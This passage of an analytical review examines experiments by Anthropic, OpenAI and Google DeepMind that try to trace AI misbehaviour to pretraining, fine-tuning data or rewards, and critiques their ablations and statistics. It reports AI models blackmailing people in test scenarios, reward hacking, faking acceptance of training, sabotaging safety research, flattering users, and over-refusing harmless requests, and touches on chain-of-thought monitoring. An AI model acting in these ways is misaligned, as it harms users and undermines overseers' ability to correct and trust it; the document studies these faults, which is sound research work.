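3. one with the documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour;
4. one with the documents, then high-quality answers to questions about the model's own values.

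All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. Those that started out better aligned still did better afterwards on the honeypots, questions about the constitution and the automated assessment. The first two versions differ only in the documents, so comparing them shows the documents' effect. The third and fourth also differ from the first in their fine-tuning data, so their lead over it can't be attributed to the documents alone.

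The reinforcement learning used only tasks that target harmlessness, which Anthropic chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The documents' effect therefore lasted through training that also discouraged misbehaviour. The experiment does not address the harder question of whether the effect would last through months of rewards for finishing coding tasks.

Another experiment directly tested the supposed gap in the safety data. The team trained Sonnet 4's base model with reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request. A second mix added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the chats. The user's words stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for the request. Misbehaviour on the honeypots fell faster with the second mix, and the difference was small but statistically significant. The experiment did not separate the effect of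 the tools from that of the system prompts.

### Finding a remedy and finding a cause

Most of these experiments added something to the original training recipe instead of removing a suspected cause. An addition can greatly reduce the rate of blackmail regardless of what effect removing the suspected cause would have had, because enough good examples could override bad behavior from any source, including a faulty reward.

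Missing data caused the blackmail only in the weak sense that the model would have behaved better with it, which is true of any remedy that works. Honeypots with ethical reasoning, advice for users and fictional stories all worked as training data, and it would be odd to say that the lack of each one separately caused Claude 4 to blackmail people.

The results of Kutasov and colleagues don't fit well with the particular gap they identify, the absence of tool use. Adding tools to the safety training had a small effect, while the advice dataset, which was plain chat, almost eliminated the problem. The two experiments used different kinds of training, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable, but the second shows that chat data can be enough if the answers are good enough. The fault seems to have been in the particular chat data Anthropic had at the time, more than in the chat format.

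The control model in the document experiments already blackmailed in 65% of cases, though it had gone through only pretraining and a light fine-tuning on chats, with no reinforcement learning of its own. This is more direct evidence that the tendency came from pretraining, but it is not quite decisive, because the chats came from a production reinforcement learning run and could have passed on habits from it. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its post-training that focused on alignment data. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, so this training did not create the problem, but it did little to remove it.

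These results count against the first explanation, that safety training rewarded the behaviour. No comparable experiment has tested the second explanation, bad generalisation from training on other skills. Such an experiment would train a model with and without the coding and agent tasks from Claude 4's reinforcement learning and compare the blackmail rates. Anthropic evidently knows how to do this, because Kutasov and colleagues use an ablation with and without a suspected environment as their example of the company's routine for investigating a fault.

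Anthropic's social media announcement of the work went further, saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* disputes this ("hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about). Commenters on the essay offer two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have drawn on stories of people blackmailing people, prompted by a scenario in which every detail points towards blackmail. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power, which the good stories then outweighed. One commenter reasonably replies that the stories do at least show that expectations from pretraining affect behaviour even after standard post-training. The stories support that broad claim much better than the narrow one about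 evil AIs, because testing the narrow claim would require pretraining a model without such text.

If a reward taught the model to seek power, training on stories of good behaviour might hide the tendency in office settings but leave it in place elsewhere, and repairing the reward would be the better fix. If the tendency came from pretraining, broad training in good character is a sensible response.

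Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their tests cover a finite set of situations, they cannot fully explain several findings, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to larger models. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in training tasks that encourage it.

### What went into the released models

All the percentages above, except the 96% for Opus 4, are for experimental models or the unmodified models they started from. The published results for production models are much less detailed. Anthropic trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on honeypots resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic applied the newer methods to every production model starting with Opus 4.5.

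Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is weak evidence that the changes worked for Haiku 4.5 itself, given what that model trained on. It is better evidence for later models, but only that the changes worked as a whole. Anthropic also revised its other training data, its reinforcement learning tasks and its rewards, and it has not published a comparison with a production model trained without the documents or the advice. The experiments make it likely that the documents and the advice contributed, but don't show how much.

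### Misalignment that starts with a reward

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that built the suspected cause, reward hacking, into the experiment from the start. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid's team ran reinforcement learning on coding environments vulnerable to such exploits. Models that learned the exploits also pretended to accept their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded these behaviors. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

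MacDiarmid and colleagues compared several mitigations, and the most reliable was inoculation prompting. The developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to exploit the grader, but the wider misalignment does not follow. The exploits alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment, and what the model has learned to associate with them must play a part.

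Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using 103 coding problems and five training runs per condition. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 across ten measures. The models that learned to exploit the grader scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models with the inoculating line scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the environment with the flaws repaired also kept misalignment low. In that version, the researchers removed the suspected cause and the effect went away, a kind of test that the second explanation of Claude's blackmail still needs.

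The remedy, inoculation prompting, is less certain than the cause. Golechha and colleagues (2026) tried a similar replication on other models and saw no measurable benefit from it, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. In both MacDiarmid's experiment and theirs, the model also received hints about the flaws. The hints make the experiments practical to run, but the results show only what can follow once a model learns to cheat, not how often that happens in ordinary training.

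Jose and Stastny then tested whether training on documents could replace the inoculating line. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view, describing reward hacking favorably when asked directly, maintaining that position when challenged, and endorsing its own exploits. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs.

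The two groups' results do not overlap. There are $\binom{9}{4} = 126$ ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. If the documents made no difference, the probability of this split would be $1/126$, or 0.008. The companies rarely report enough separate training runs for this calculation in their own safety experiments.

This result complicates the favourable result for Claude's constitution documents. Jose and Stastny found that documents could add a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, which persisted through reinforcement learning. Documents meant to override an existing association had much less predictable effects. Kutasov and colleagues believe that their documents work by changing expectations the model absorbed from science fiction, which seems closer to overriding. The two findings may still be compatible, since Anthropic's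 test rewarded harmless behaviour and Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. The findings suggest that a model's stated values are a poor predictor of how it will respond to later training.

### The same conversations with a different reward

In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with synthetic conversations that reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The baseline had the same starting point and amount of compute but trained only on the standard mix. Jagadeesh and colleagues used no synthetic documents beforehand, so the effect does not depend on that technique.

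The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not built for this purpose. Across all 53, its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In one version, the replacement data contained only conversations about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average, and many of these were unrelated to medicine. On coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its chain of thought rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general misalignment test rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance. In the reverse experiment, which removed health and science from the conversations, the model's answers on health still improved.

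The most useful control separates the effect of the data from that of the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same mixed-topic conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, it was no better than the baseline, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. In Anthropic's ablation of its advice data, training on difficult conversations also achieved very little until the developers improved the responses the model learned to give.

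This control covers only the mixed-topic data. The health-only run changed the data and the reward together, so applying the same explanation to its surprising transfer from medicine to coding is an assumption.

The published error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. This matters because the model trained for good traits also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering test and 4.7 on graduate-level science questions, which is surprising given its training data. Either such training helps more broadly than expected or the baseline run was somewhat unlucky. The helpfulness control makes bad luck less likely, since it was a separate run and scored close to the baseline on the alignment tests. Repeating the main pair of runs three or four times would give stronger evidence.

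Refusals explain some of the improvement, though apparently not most of it. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the new model was still ahead on 19 of 20 evaluations. In a separate search for safety fixes on an open 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that their highest-scoring candidate, at 48 points, refused too many harmless requests. The best candidate that met all their conditions scored 22.

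The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. This is a better guide than the headline figure to what users might notice. OpenAI says it uses health data throughout the training of its released models, but the paper compares experimental runs.

### Good traits in Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal research update from June 2026, tests much the same two methods that Anthropic had used. The team wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate documents describing a Gemini with those traits and chats in which the assistant displays them. They trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on different amounts of each.

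All the training chats were single exchanges in which a user wants advice. The four safety tests were deliberately different from these chats. In one, the model plays a therapist, and another model playing a client tries to get it to endorse delusions. In two others, the model acts as an agent under pressure to break rules. In the fourth, an auditor adapts its approach over five turns. Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, by amounts Google DeepMind describes as mild to significant. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats. Scores for general ability stayed mostly flat.

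The team spent many weeks working on documents before getting any benefit. Early models could recite the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some lost the ability to use tools, which can look like good behaviour on a test of agents because a model that cannot use a tool cannot easily misuse it. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant seemed to help. The team says it generally did not run comprehensive ablations of such choices, so its tips reflect what differed between the attempts that worked and those that failed.

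The team ran one ablation to test a suspected cause. A version of the model had done worse on the delusion test, and many of its training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected these openings because a model that begins by sympathising may go on to agree. They removed those examples and retrained, but the delusion score hardly changed.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the openings did not cause the problem. Filtering only reduced the share of responses that opened with emotional validation from 26% to 20%, so the experiment changed the suspected cause only a little. The team's earlier Google DeepMind post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that filtering suspect examples often works surprisingly poorly. The ablation was still worth running because it cast doubt on a diagnosis that had seemed convincing from reading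 the data, which adding better data would never have done.

### A search that starts from a production checkpoint

Chen and colleagues came closest to experimenting on a production model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial supervised training on alignment, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gave the released model. Sonnet 5 could write or select training data but could not change the training method.

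An automated auditor scored each attempt on ten failures together, including deception, sycophancy and help with harmful requests. For joint searches of this kind, Chen and colleagues use the score

$$\frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of failures that improved and $c_i$ is the share of the possible improvement achieved on each. A fix that helps with only one failure can score at most a tenth. The team also rejected any candidate that made one of the ten significantly worse, refused more harmless requests or showed more awareness of being under test.

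Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained around 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public data. For comparison, the published recipe for Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Sonnet 5's best dataset brought the checkpoint to 65%, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The experiment shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can produce large changes in a near-production model, at least on what the audit measures. It does not show that most of Anthropic's alignment training is unnecessary. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, and picking the best of 50 noisy scores overstates the winner's performance. The production training also had to deal with many problems outside the ten. The experiment searched for a remedy and does not establish why the checkpoint misbehaved.

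Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues did try to separate the effects of the training data and the training objective. The automated researchers tried to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence, in a 2-billion-parameter model. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. Limited to supervised fine-tuning, with any data they liked, they closed 4.5%. Allowing one extra term in the objective, which trains the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. For that model and that fault, the objective mattered much more than the data. Yet on the Opus checkpoint, changing the data alone got most of the way to the released model's score. The two experiments differ in model size, earlier training, faults and test, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

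## Safety experiments that locate a behaviour in the training pipeline

Better training data can remove a behaviour without showing which stage of training produced it. Testing the model partway through training is a more direct way to find the stage. If the model misbehaves as often after the early stages as it does when finished, the later stages are probably not the source.

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with Gemini's own mix of examples. The team skipped the later training stages, including reinforcement learning, and compared these SFT-only models with the released ones. It was surprised to find that the SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly, and concluded that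 most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together.

### Stopping after supervised fine-tuning

The team used five groups of tests:

- a published benchmark called ODCV;
- single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool, where a judge model decided whether Gemini made the wrong choice and whether it had noticed that it was in a test;
- harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure needless refusals, and harmful prompts, to measure unsafe answers;
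- a coding task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it could not edit, and a judge looked for cheating;
- 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts from Google's AI Studio, where judges searched the model's reasoning and answers for a list of unwanted behaviours.

Google DeepMind published the results as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals and gave no scores in the text. Readers can see that the bars are close together but have to estimate the differences by eye.

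A small or noisy test makes almost any two models look alike. The test on user prompts should be the most precise, with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points for a behaviour that appears in 1% of 50,000 answers. But the team warns that many of the answers its judges flagged were probably false alarms, which make differences between models harder to see. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and the true rate of a behaviour is 0.1% in one model and 0.2% in the other, the judge will flag about 1.1% and 1.2% of their answers. A twofold difference in misbehaviour then appears on the chart as two bars of nearly equal height.

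The experiment also treats everything after SFT as one component. Production training might include some reinforcement learning that improves conduct and some, such as training on coding tasks, that makes it worse. If the two roughly cancelled out, the SFT-only and production models would match even though both kinds of training had effects. Testing this would take at least two more models, each trained with only one kind of reinforcement learning.

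Readers who commented on the post suggested another explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is not very good. If so, the result describes Google's training rather than the method in general. The team cautions against applying the finding to other model families and adds that future versions of Gemini may differ. OpenAI's experiment with rewards for good traits supports this caution, since changing 5% of the reinforcement learning mix improved conduct on most tests.

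Another reader asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the production run. If not, the two models in each pair differ in more than the missing stages. A third asked how much pretraining contributed. The experiment can't show this because it doesn't include a pretraining-only model. Even if it did, that model would do badly on most of these tests simply because it doesn't behave like an assistant. The post's title credits SFT alone, which is more than the evidence supports.

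### Reinforcement learning at one remove

A bigger problem with ruling out reinforcement learning is that developers often use a finished model to write SFT examples for the next one, as DeepSeek did with R1. If the finished model picked up a behaviour during its own reinforcement learning, its examples may pass that behaviour on to a model that has had no reinforcement learning.

Let $Y(T,1)$ be the rate of some behaviour in a model that learned from teacher $T$ and then went through reinforcement learning, and $Y(T,0)$ the rate in a model that stopped after learning from the teacher. The stage comparison estimates

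$$Y(T,1)-Y(T,0)$$

The teacher's own reinforcement learning affects both terms, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference. To measure that effect, Google would need to compare $Y(T,0)$ with $Y(T_0,0)$, where $T_0$ is a version of the teacher without reinforcement learning.

Cheating to get a better score is the kind of behaviour one would most expect reinforcement learning to teach. Yet in the coding task, the SFT-only models, which had never been trained on a reward they could exploit, cheated at a similar rate to the production models. They could have learned to cheat from pretraining text, or from examples by a teacher model that had learned it through reinforcement learning, and comparing training stages can't separate these explanations. Google DeepMind's next post in the series attributes some of Gemini's odd behaviour to its "SFT teacher model", but doesn't identify the teacher.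 It adds that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, "e.g. via RL".

How the teacher model was trained matters a great deal for the claim that reinforcement learning is harmless, but hardly at all for fixing the next Gemini. If bad habits come from the supervised examples, those examples are a good place to intervene however the teacher was trained.

Developers can compare some training stages without retraining, by testing checkpoints they have already saved. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested checkpoints from two large reinforcement learning runs and found little overall change in how useful the models' reasoning was to a monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) also examined pretraining, architecture and model-generated data, and they expect monitoring to become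 harder. Testing checkpoints can show when a behaviour changed, but finding out which component of training was responsible takes another training run.

### Same prompts, different answers

If SFT is where Gemini acquires its bad habits, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that display them and delete those examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why this so often disappoints. The team studied three habits of SFT-only Gemini:

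- **Date confusion.** Asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubts that it really is 2026. The test has 800 prompts, and the score is the share of answers that express such doubt.
- **Blackmail.** The test is a modified version of Anthropic's office scenario.
- **Negative emotion.** The tester keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

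The team considered seven explanations for why filters failed, which placed the cause in pretraining, the prompts or the answers. Pretraining might have fixed the habit so firmly that any SFT data would bring it out. The prompts might never cover the relevant situation, so that the model falls back on pretraining, or some of them might push the model in a strange direction. The answers might contain versions of the habit too mild for a filter to catch, or statistical traces that no reader would notice. They might also suggest a kind of assistant that would have the habit, even if the examples never showed it.

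To tell these apart, the team borrowed parts from the fully open Olmo 3 training pipeline, which did not produce the three habits. The method has four steps.

1. Draw 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and keep them fixed.
2. Collect four sets of answers to those prompts. One is the set that Olmo's developers used, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.
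3. Fine-tune the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately, and test the resulting models for the three habits.
4. If the choice of teacher matters, combine two sets, taking some answers from one teacher and the rest from the other, to find out which prompts make the difference.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3 Flash was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same in both cases, which suggests that the answers were the main cause. Results with answers from Kimi and GLM fitted this pattern, so an oddity of the Olmo answers is unlikely to explain it. In general, the more a behaviour appeared in the model that supplied the answers, the more it appeared in the model trained on them.

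The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. Copying the teachers can't fully explain the extra blackmail, which must also depend on something else, perhaps a broader trait that the answers convey or something in the student's pretraining. The result is also evidence against hidden statistical traces as the cause, because earlier work found that these pass traits between models that start from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different ones.

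The results differed for negative emotion, which fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts but changed little with the choice of teacher. Pretraining also seems to matter, since the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after training on Olmo's data. No single stage or ingredient therefore explains all three of the model's habits.

The post gives numbers only for the sizes of the datasets and again shows the rates in charts. Google did not release the 800 test prompts with it. A reader who asked for them had run a quick check on open-weight models and found that Google's Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen. This is weak evidence about Gemini, but it suggests that date confusion may be less specific to Google's models than the team supposed.

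### Dates and role-play

The team next looked for the prompts that mattered, starting with a random mixture as a baseline. As the share of Gemini's answers rose, date confusion rose almost linearly, so replacing a random 7% of the answers should remove roughly 7% of the effect. Blackmail rates were noisier, and blackmail appeared with a smaller share of Gemini's answers.

Then the team guessed which prompts might be responsible. For date confusion it picked the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail it picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play. It retrained the model with each subset swapped or dropped, and the two cases came out the same way:

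| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all the other prompts | Habit in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Present, hardly changed |
| None, prompts dropped | Olmo's | Absent |

For date confusion, the third and fourth rows differ only in how 734 examples with suspect Gemini answers were handled. The confusion disappeared when Olmo's answers replaced Gemini's, but persisted when Gemini's answers were removed without replacement.

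Dropping the prompts may leave the model with few examples that deal with dates, so it generalises from the 9,266 remaining answers, which come from a teacher model that tends to doubt the date. Swapping gives it hundreds of examples of an assistant mentioning dates matter-of-factly. The team describes the behaviour as leaking in from neighbouring examples, but does not know whether it comes from milder instances of the habit or from a general impression of what sort of assistant Gemini is.

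The team attributes the blackmail to Gemini's tendency to role-play, which a student model learns from it along with the blackmail. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about dates. The team tried several other subsets, including refusals and answers that mention being in a simulation. None of them affected date confusion more than their size would predict, which suggests that the date prompts have a specific effect. But almost all of them affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where one of the models had refused, was enough to increase it. Since nearly every subset affected blackmail, the large effect of the role-play prompts is weaker evidence that role-play is the cause.

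Ability is a further complication. A model can only blackmail someone if it notices the opportunity, so

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices})\times P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{notices})$$

The finished Olmo model almost never noticed, so its clean record is little evidence of its character. The version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers is more informative, because it noticed only slightly less often than the other versions and, when it did notice, was the least likely to go ahead. Training on Olmo's answers therefore seems to have changed what the model was inclined to do as well as what it was able to notice.

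### What removing data can miss

The team calls these subsets both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but the results support only "sufficient". Gemini's answers to the chosen prompts produced the behaviour even when all the other answers were Olmo's. The subsets weren't necessary, because the behaviour survived when the team dropped those prompts altogether, which shows that the rest of Gemini's answers were also sufficient.

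Either the suspect answers or Gemini's other answers are enough to produce the habit. In the coding assistant example in the opening section, by contrast, two causes had to occur together, so removing either one nearly solved the problem. If the habit scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, removing the suspect answers changes the score by $1-1=0$ while Gemini's other answers remain, but by $1-0=1$ when Olmo's have already replaced those other answers. A developer who ran only the first ablation would conclude that the suspect data had no effect.

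The effect of a swap has two parts. Write $G$ for Gemini's answers to the chosen prompts, $O$ for Olmo's and $\varnothing$ for no examples, with Gemini's answers everywhere else. Then

$$Y(G)-Y(O) = [Y(G)-Y(\varnothing)] + [Y(\varnothing)-Y(O)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing the bad examples, and the second is the effect of adding good ones. In both of Google DeepMind's cases, the effect of removing the bad examples was close to zero, so nearly all the improvement came from adding good ones. A successful swap therefore does not prove that the replaced examples caused the problem. Similarly, Anthropic's success with advice data did not prove that a lack of such data had caused blackmail.

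A published ablation that only removes data is more informative when the behaviour disappears than when it stays. If a behaviour disappears when a developer removes a dataset, and a random cut of the same size has no such effect, that is good evidence that the dataset contributed. If the behaviour stays, the dataset may not have contributed, or other data may be teaching the same thing. Google DeepMind tried to stop a model agreeing with delusions by filtering out sympathetic openings, but this failed, and either explanation could account for the result.

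Asking the teacher model to answer the same prompts without those openings, and training on the new answers, would have been a stronger test.

Removing examples also changes the mix of prompts and the amount of training data. A swap keeps both fixed, which the team argues avoids the overfitting that can occur when only a narrow set of examples remains. It also changes the model more than deleting a few examples would, so the effect is easier to detect. Many methods of training data attribution, which try to trace a behaviour to particular examples, estimate what would happen if a few examples were missing. They suit a behaviour that depends on those few examples but will tend to miss one that thousands of examples support.

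Swaps have their own confound, because Olmo's answers differ from Gemini's in length, tone and reasoning style as well as in how they treat dates. The Kimi and GLM sets help, since they presumably differ from Gemini's in other ways, but the team used them to compare whole datasets, not to test the 734 date prompts. A cleaner replacement would be Gemini's answers with only the expressions of doubt edited out.

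Results from Olmo's prompts also may not carry over to production. The team has not yet tried the most relevant combination, Gemini's full set of SFT prompts with another teacher's answers. The results show that a teacher's answers can give Gemini 3 Flash these habits. They make it likely, but do not prove, that the production model got them this way.

### Two accounts of blackmail

Google DeepMind traces blackmail mostly to the teacher's answers in SFT. Anthropic traces it to pretraining, and says its safety training didn't cover the situation. The two explanations mostly answer different questions about different models. Anthropic asked what Claude falls back on when its safety training gives no guidance. Google DeepMind held the pretrained model fixed and asked which SFT answers bring out the behaviour, so its comparison can't measure what pretraining contributed.

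The dramatic stories that Kutasov and colleagues blame fit well with Google DeepMind's idea about role-play. The model could learn these stories in pretraining, and the teacher's answers could then encourage it to act them out.

Google DeepMind found that SFT on Olmo's answers kept blackmail low without any special documents or stories. This is evidence against a strong version of the pretraining account, in which the habit is so deeply fixed that any SFT data would bring it out. Anthropic never made so strong a claim, and its own remedy included SFT data that nearly eliminated the problem.

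Both companies had the same difficulty with filters. Filtering its honeypot transcripts for good conduct helped Anthropic only modestly, and selecting them by scores from the model it used to predict human preferences worked even worse. Changing how the responses were written helped far more, and is close to what Google DeepMind did by changing the teacher. Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher for its advice data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct.

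Anthropic's case that blackmail comes from pretraining rests partly on the high blackmail rate of its lightly fine-tuned control model. That model could have picked up the habit from the production model that wrote the assistant's side of its training chats. Google DeepMind's results make this worry more serious, because 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts were enough to pass on a tendency to blackmail, and fewer than a hundred were enough to increase it. If the control model picked up the habit this way, its high rate is much weaker evidence about pretraining than it seemed.

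Other evidence for pretraining's role does not depend on that control. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of AI in the pretraining data affected a model's later behaviour, and that post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it. This makes Anthropic's general mechanism credible, but does not establish how much of Claude's blackmail came from it.

Anthropic could settle much of this with a fairly small experiment that fine-tunes the same Claude base model on the same chat prompts, but with the assistant's replies rewritten by a teacher model that does not blackmail. If the blackmail rate stayed high, the tendency would almost certainly come from pretraining. If the rate fell sharply, as it did for Gemini, the result would be harder to interpret, because good replies can suppress a tendency that came from pretraining. Anthropic would then need another set of replies,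 written by people or by a model with no post-training, to see how the base model behaves without a teacher's influence in either direction.

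## Post-mortems of faults found in released models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic designed their experiments on blackmail around questions they had chosen. A company that discovers a fault in a model already in use has a harder task, because it must work back from the outcome to a cause, and the training recipe has usually changed in many ways since the last release. The account it publishes afterwards is a post-mortem, the software engineers' term for a report on an outage. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared OpenAI's explanation of why ChatGPT had started flattering people to a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was a personality bug.

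After an outage, engineers can often undo one change and watch the service recover within minutes, but undoing one change to a model's training means training the model again. Most post-mortems of model faults therefore rely on records the company already has, such as user traffic, reward scores and saved checkpoints. These records can narrow down the possible causes, but confirming a cause requires training a model without it.

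### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy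 in check. It thought the button data had probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It was even less sure about memory, which it had seen increase sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI had, in one sense, tested each change in this update alone. It usually tries out many small adjustments separately, combines the good ones into a single model and evaluates that model. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. But the evaluations covered things like mathematics, coding, chat performance and resistance to malicious users, and none of those that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore run something close to the right ablations without measuring the relevant outcome. A trial with a small number of users didn't reveal the problem either, since those users liked the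 new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Changes that are harmless separately could cause trouble together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the button reward and some other change each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common. Even a perfect test for sycophancy might have found little wrong with either change alone.

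OpenAI published no experiment that tests its explanation. Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so it shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update. The new system prompt could have reduced flattery regardless of the cause.

Three changes, each present or absent, give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. OpenAI already had the old model and the full update, and presumably still had the models from its separate tests, which makes five of the eight (ignoring the update's other changes). Running a new sycophancy test on those saved models would have required no training and would have shown whether the button reward caused flattery by itself. Three more training runs, one for each pair of changes, would have completed the set. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which should help it catch the next case, but it reported no such results for this one.

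### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers a sillier fault and has much better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed only because it was already checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff saw a bigger one.

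ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as many goblins as the average response of any other kind.

A difference that large rules out a general internet fashion for goblins as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that training on the Nerdy personality created the habit. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

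OpenAI then examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets the 76.2% figure covers. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance. OpenAI was searching several reward signals for one that stood out, which raises the risk of a chance finding, but the traffic figures had already pointed strongly to this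 signal.

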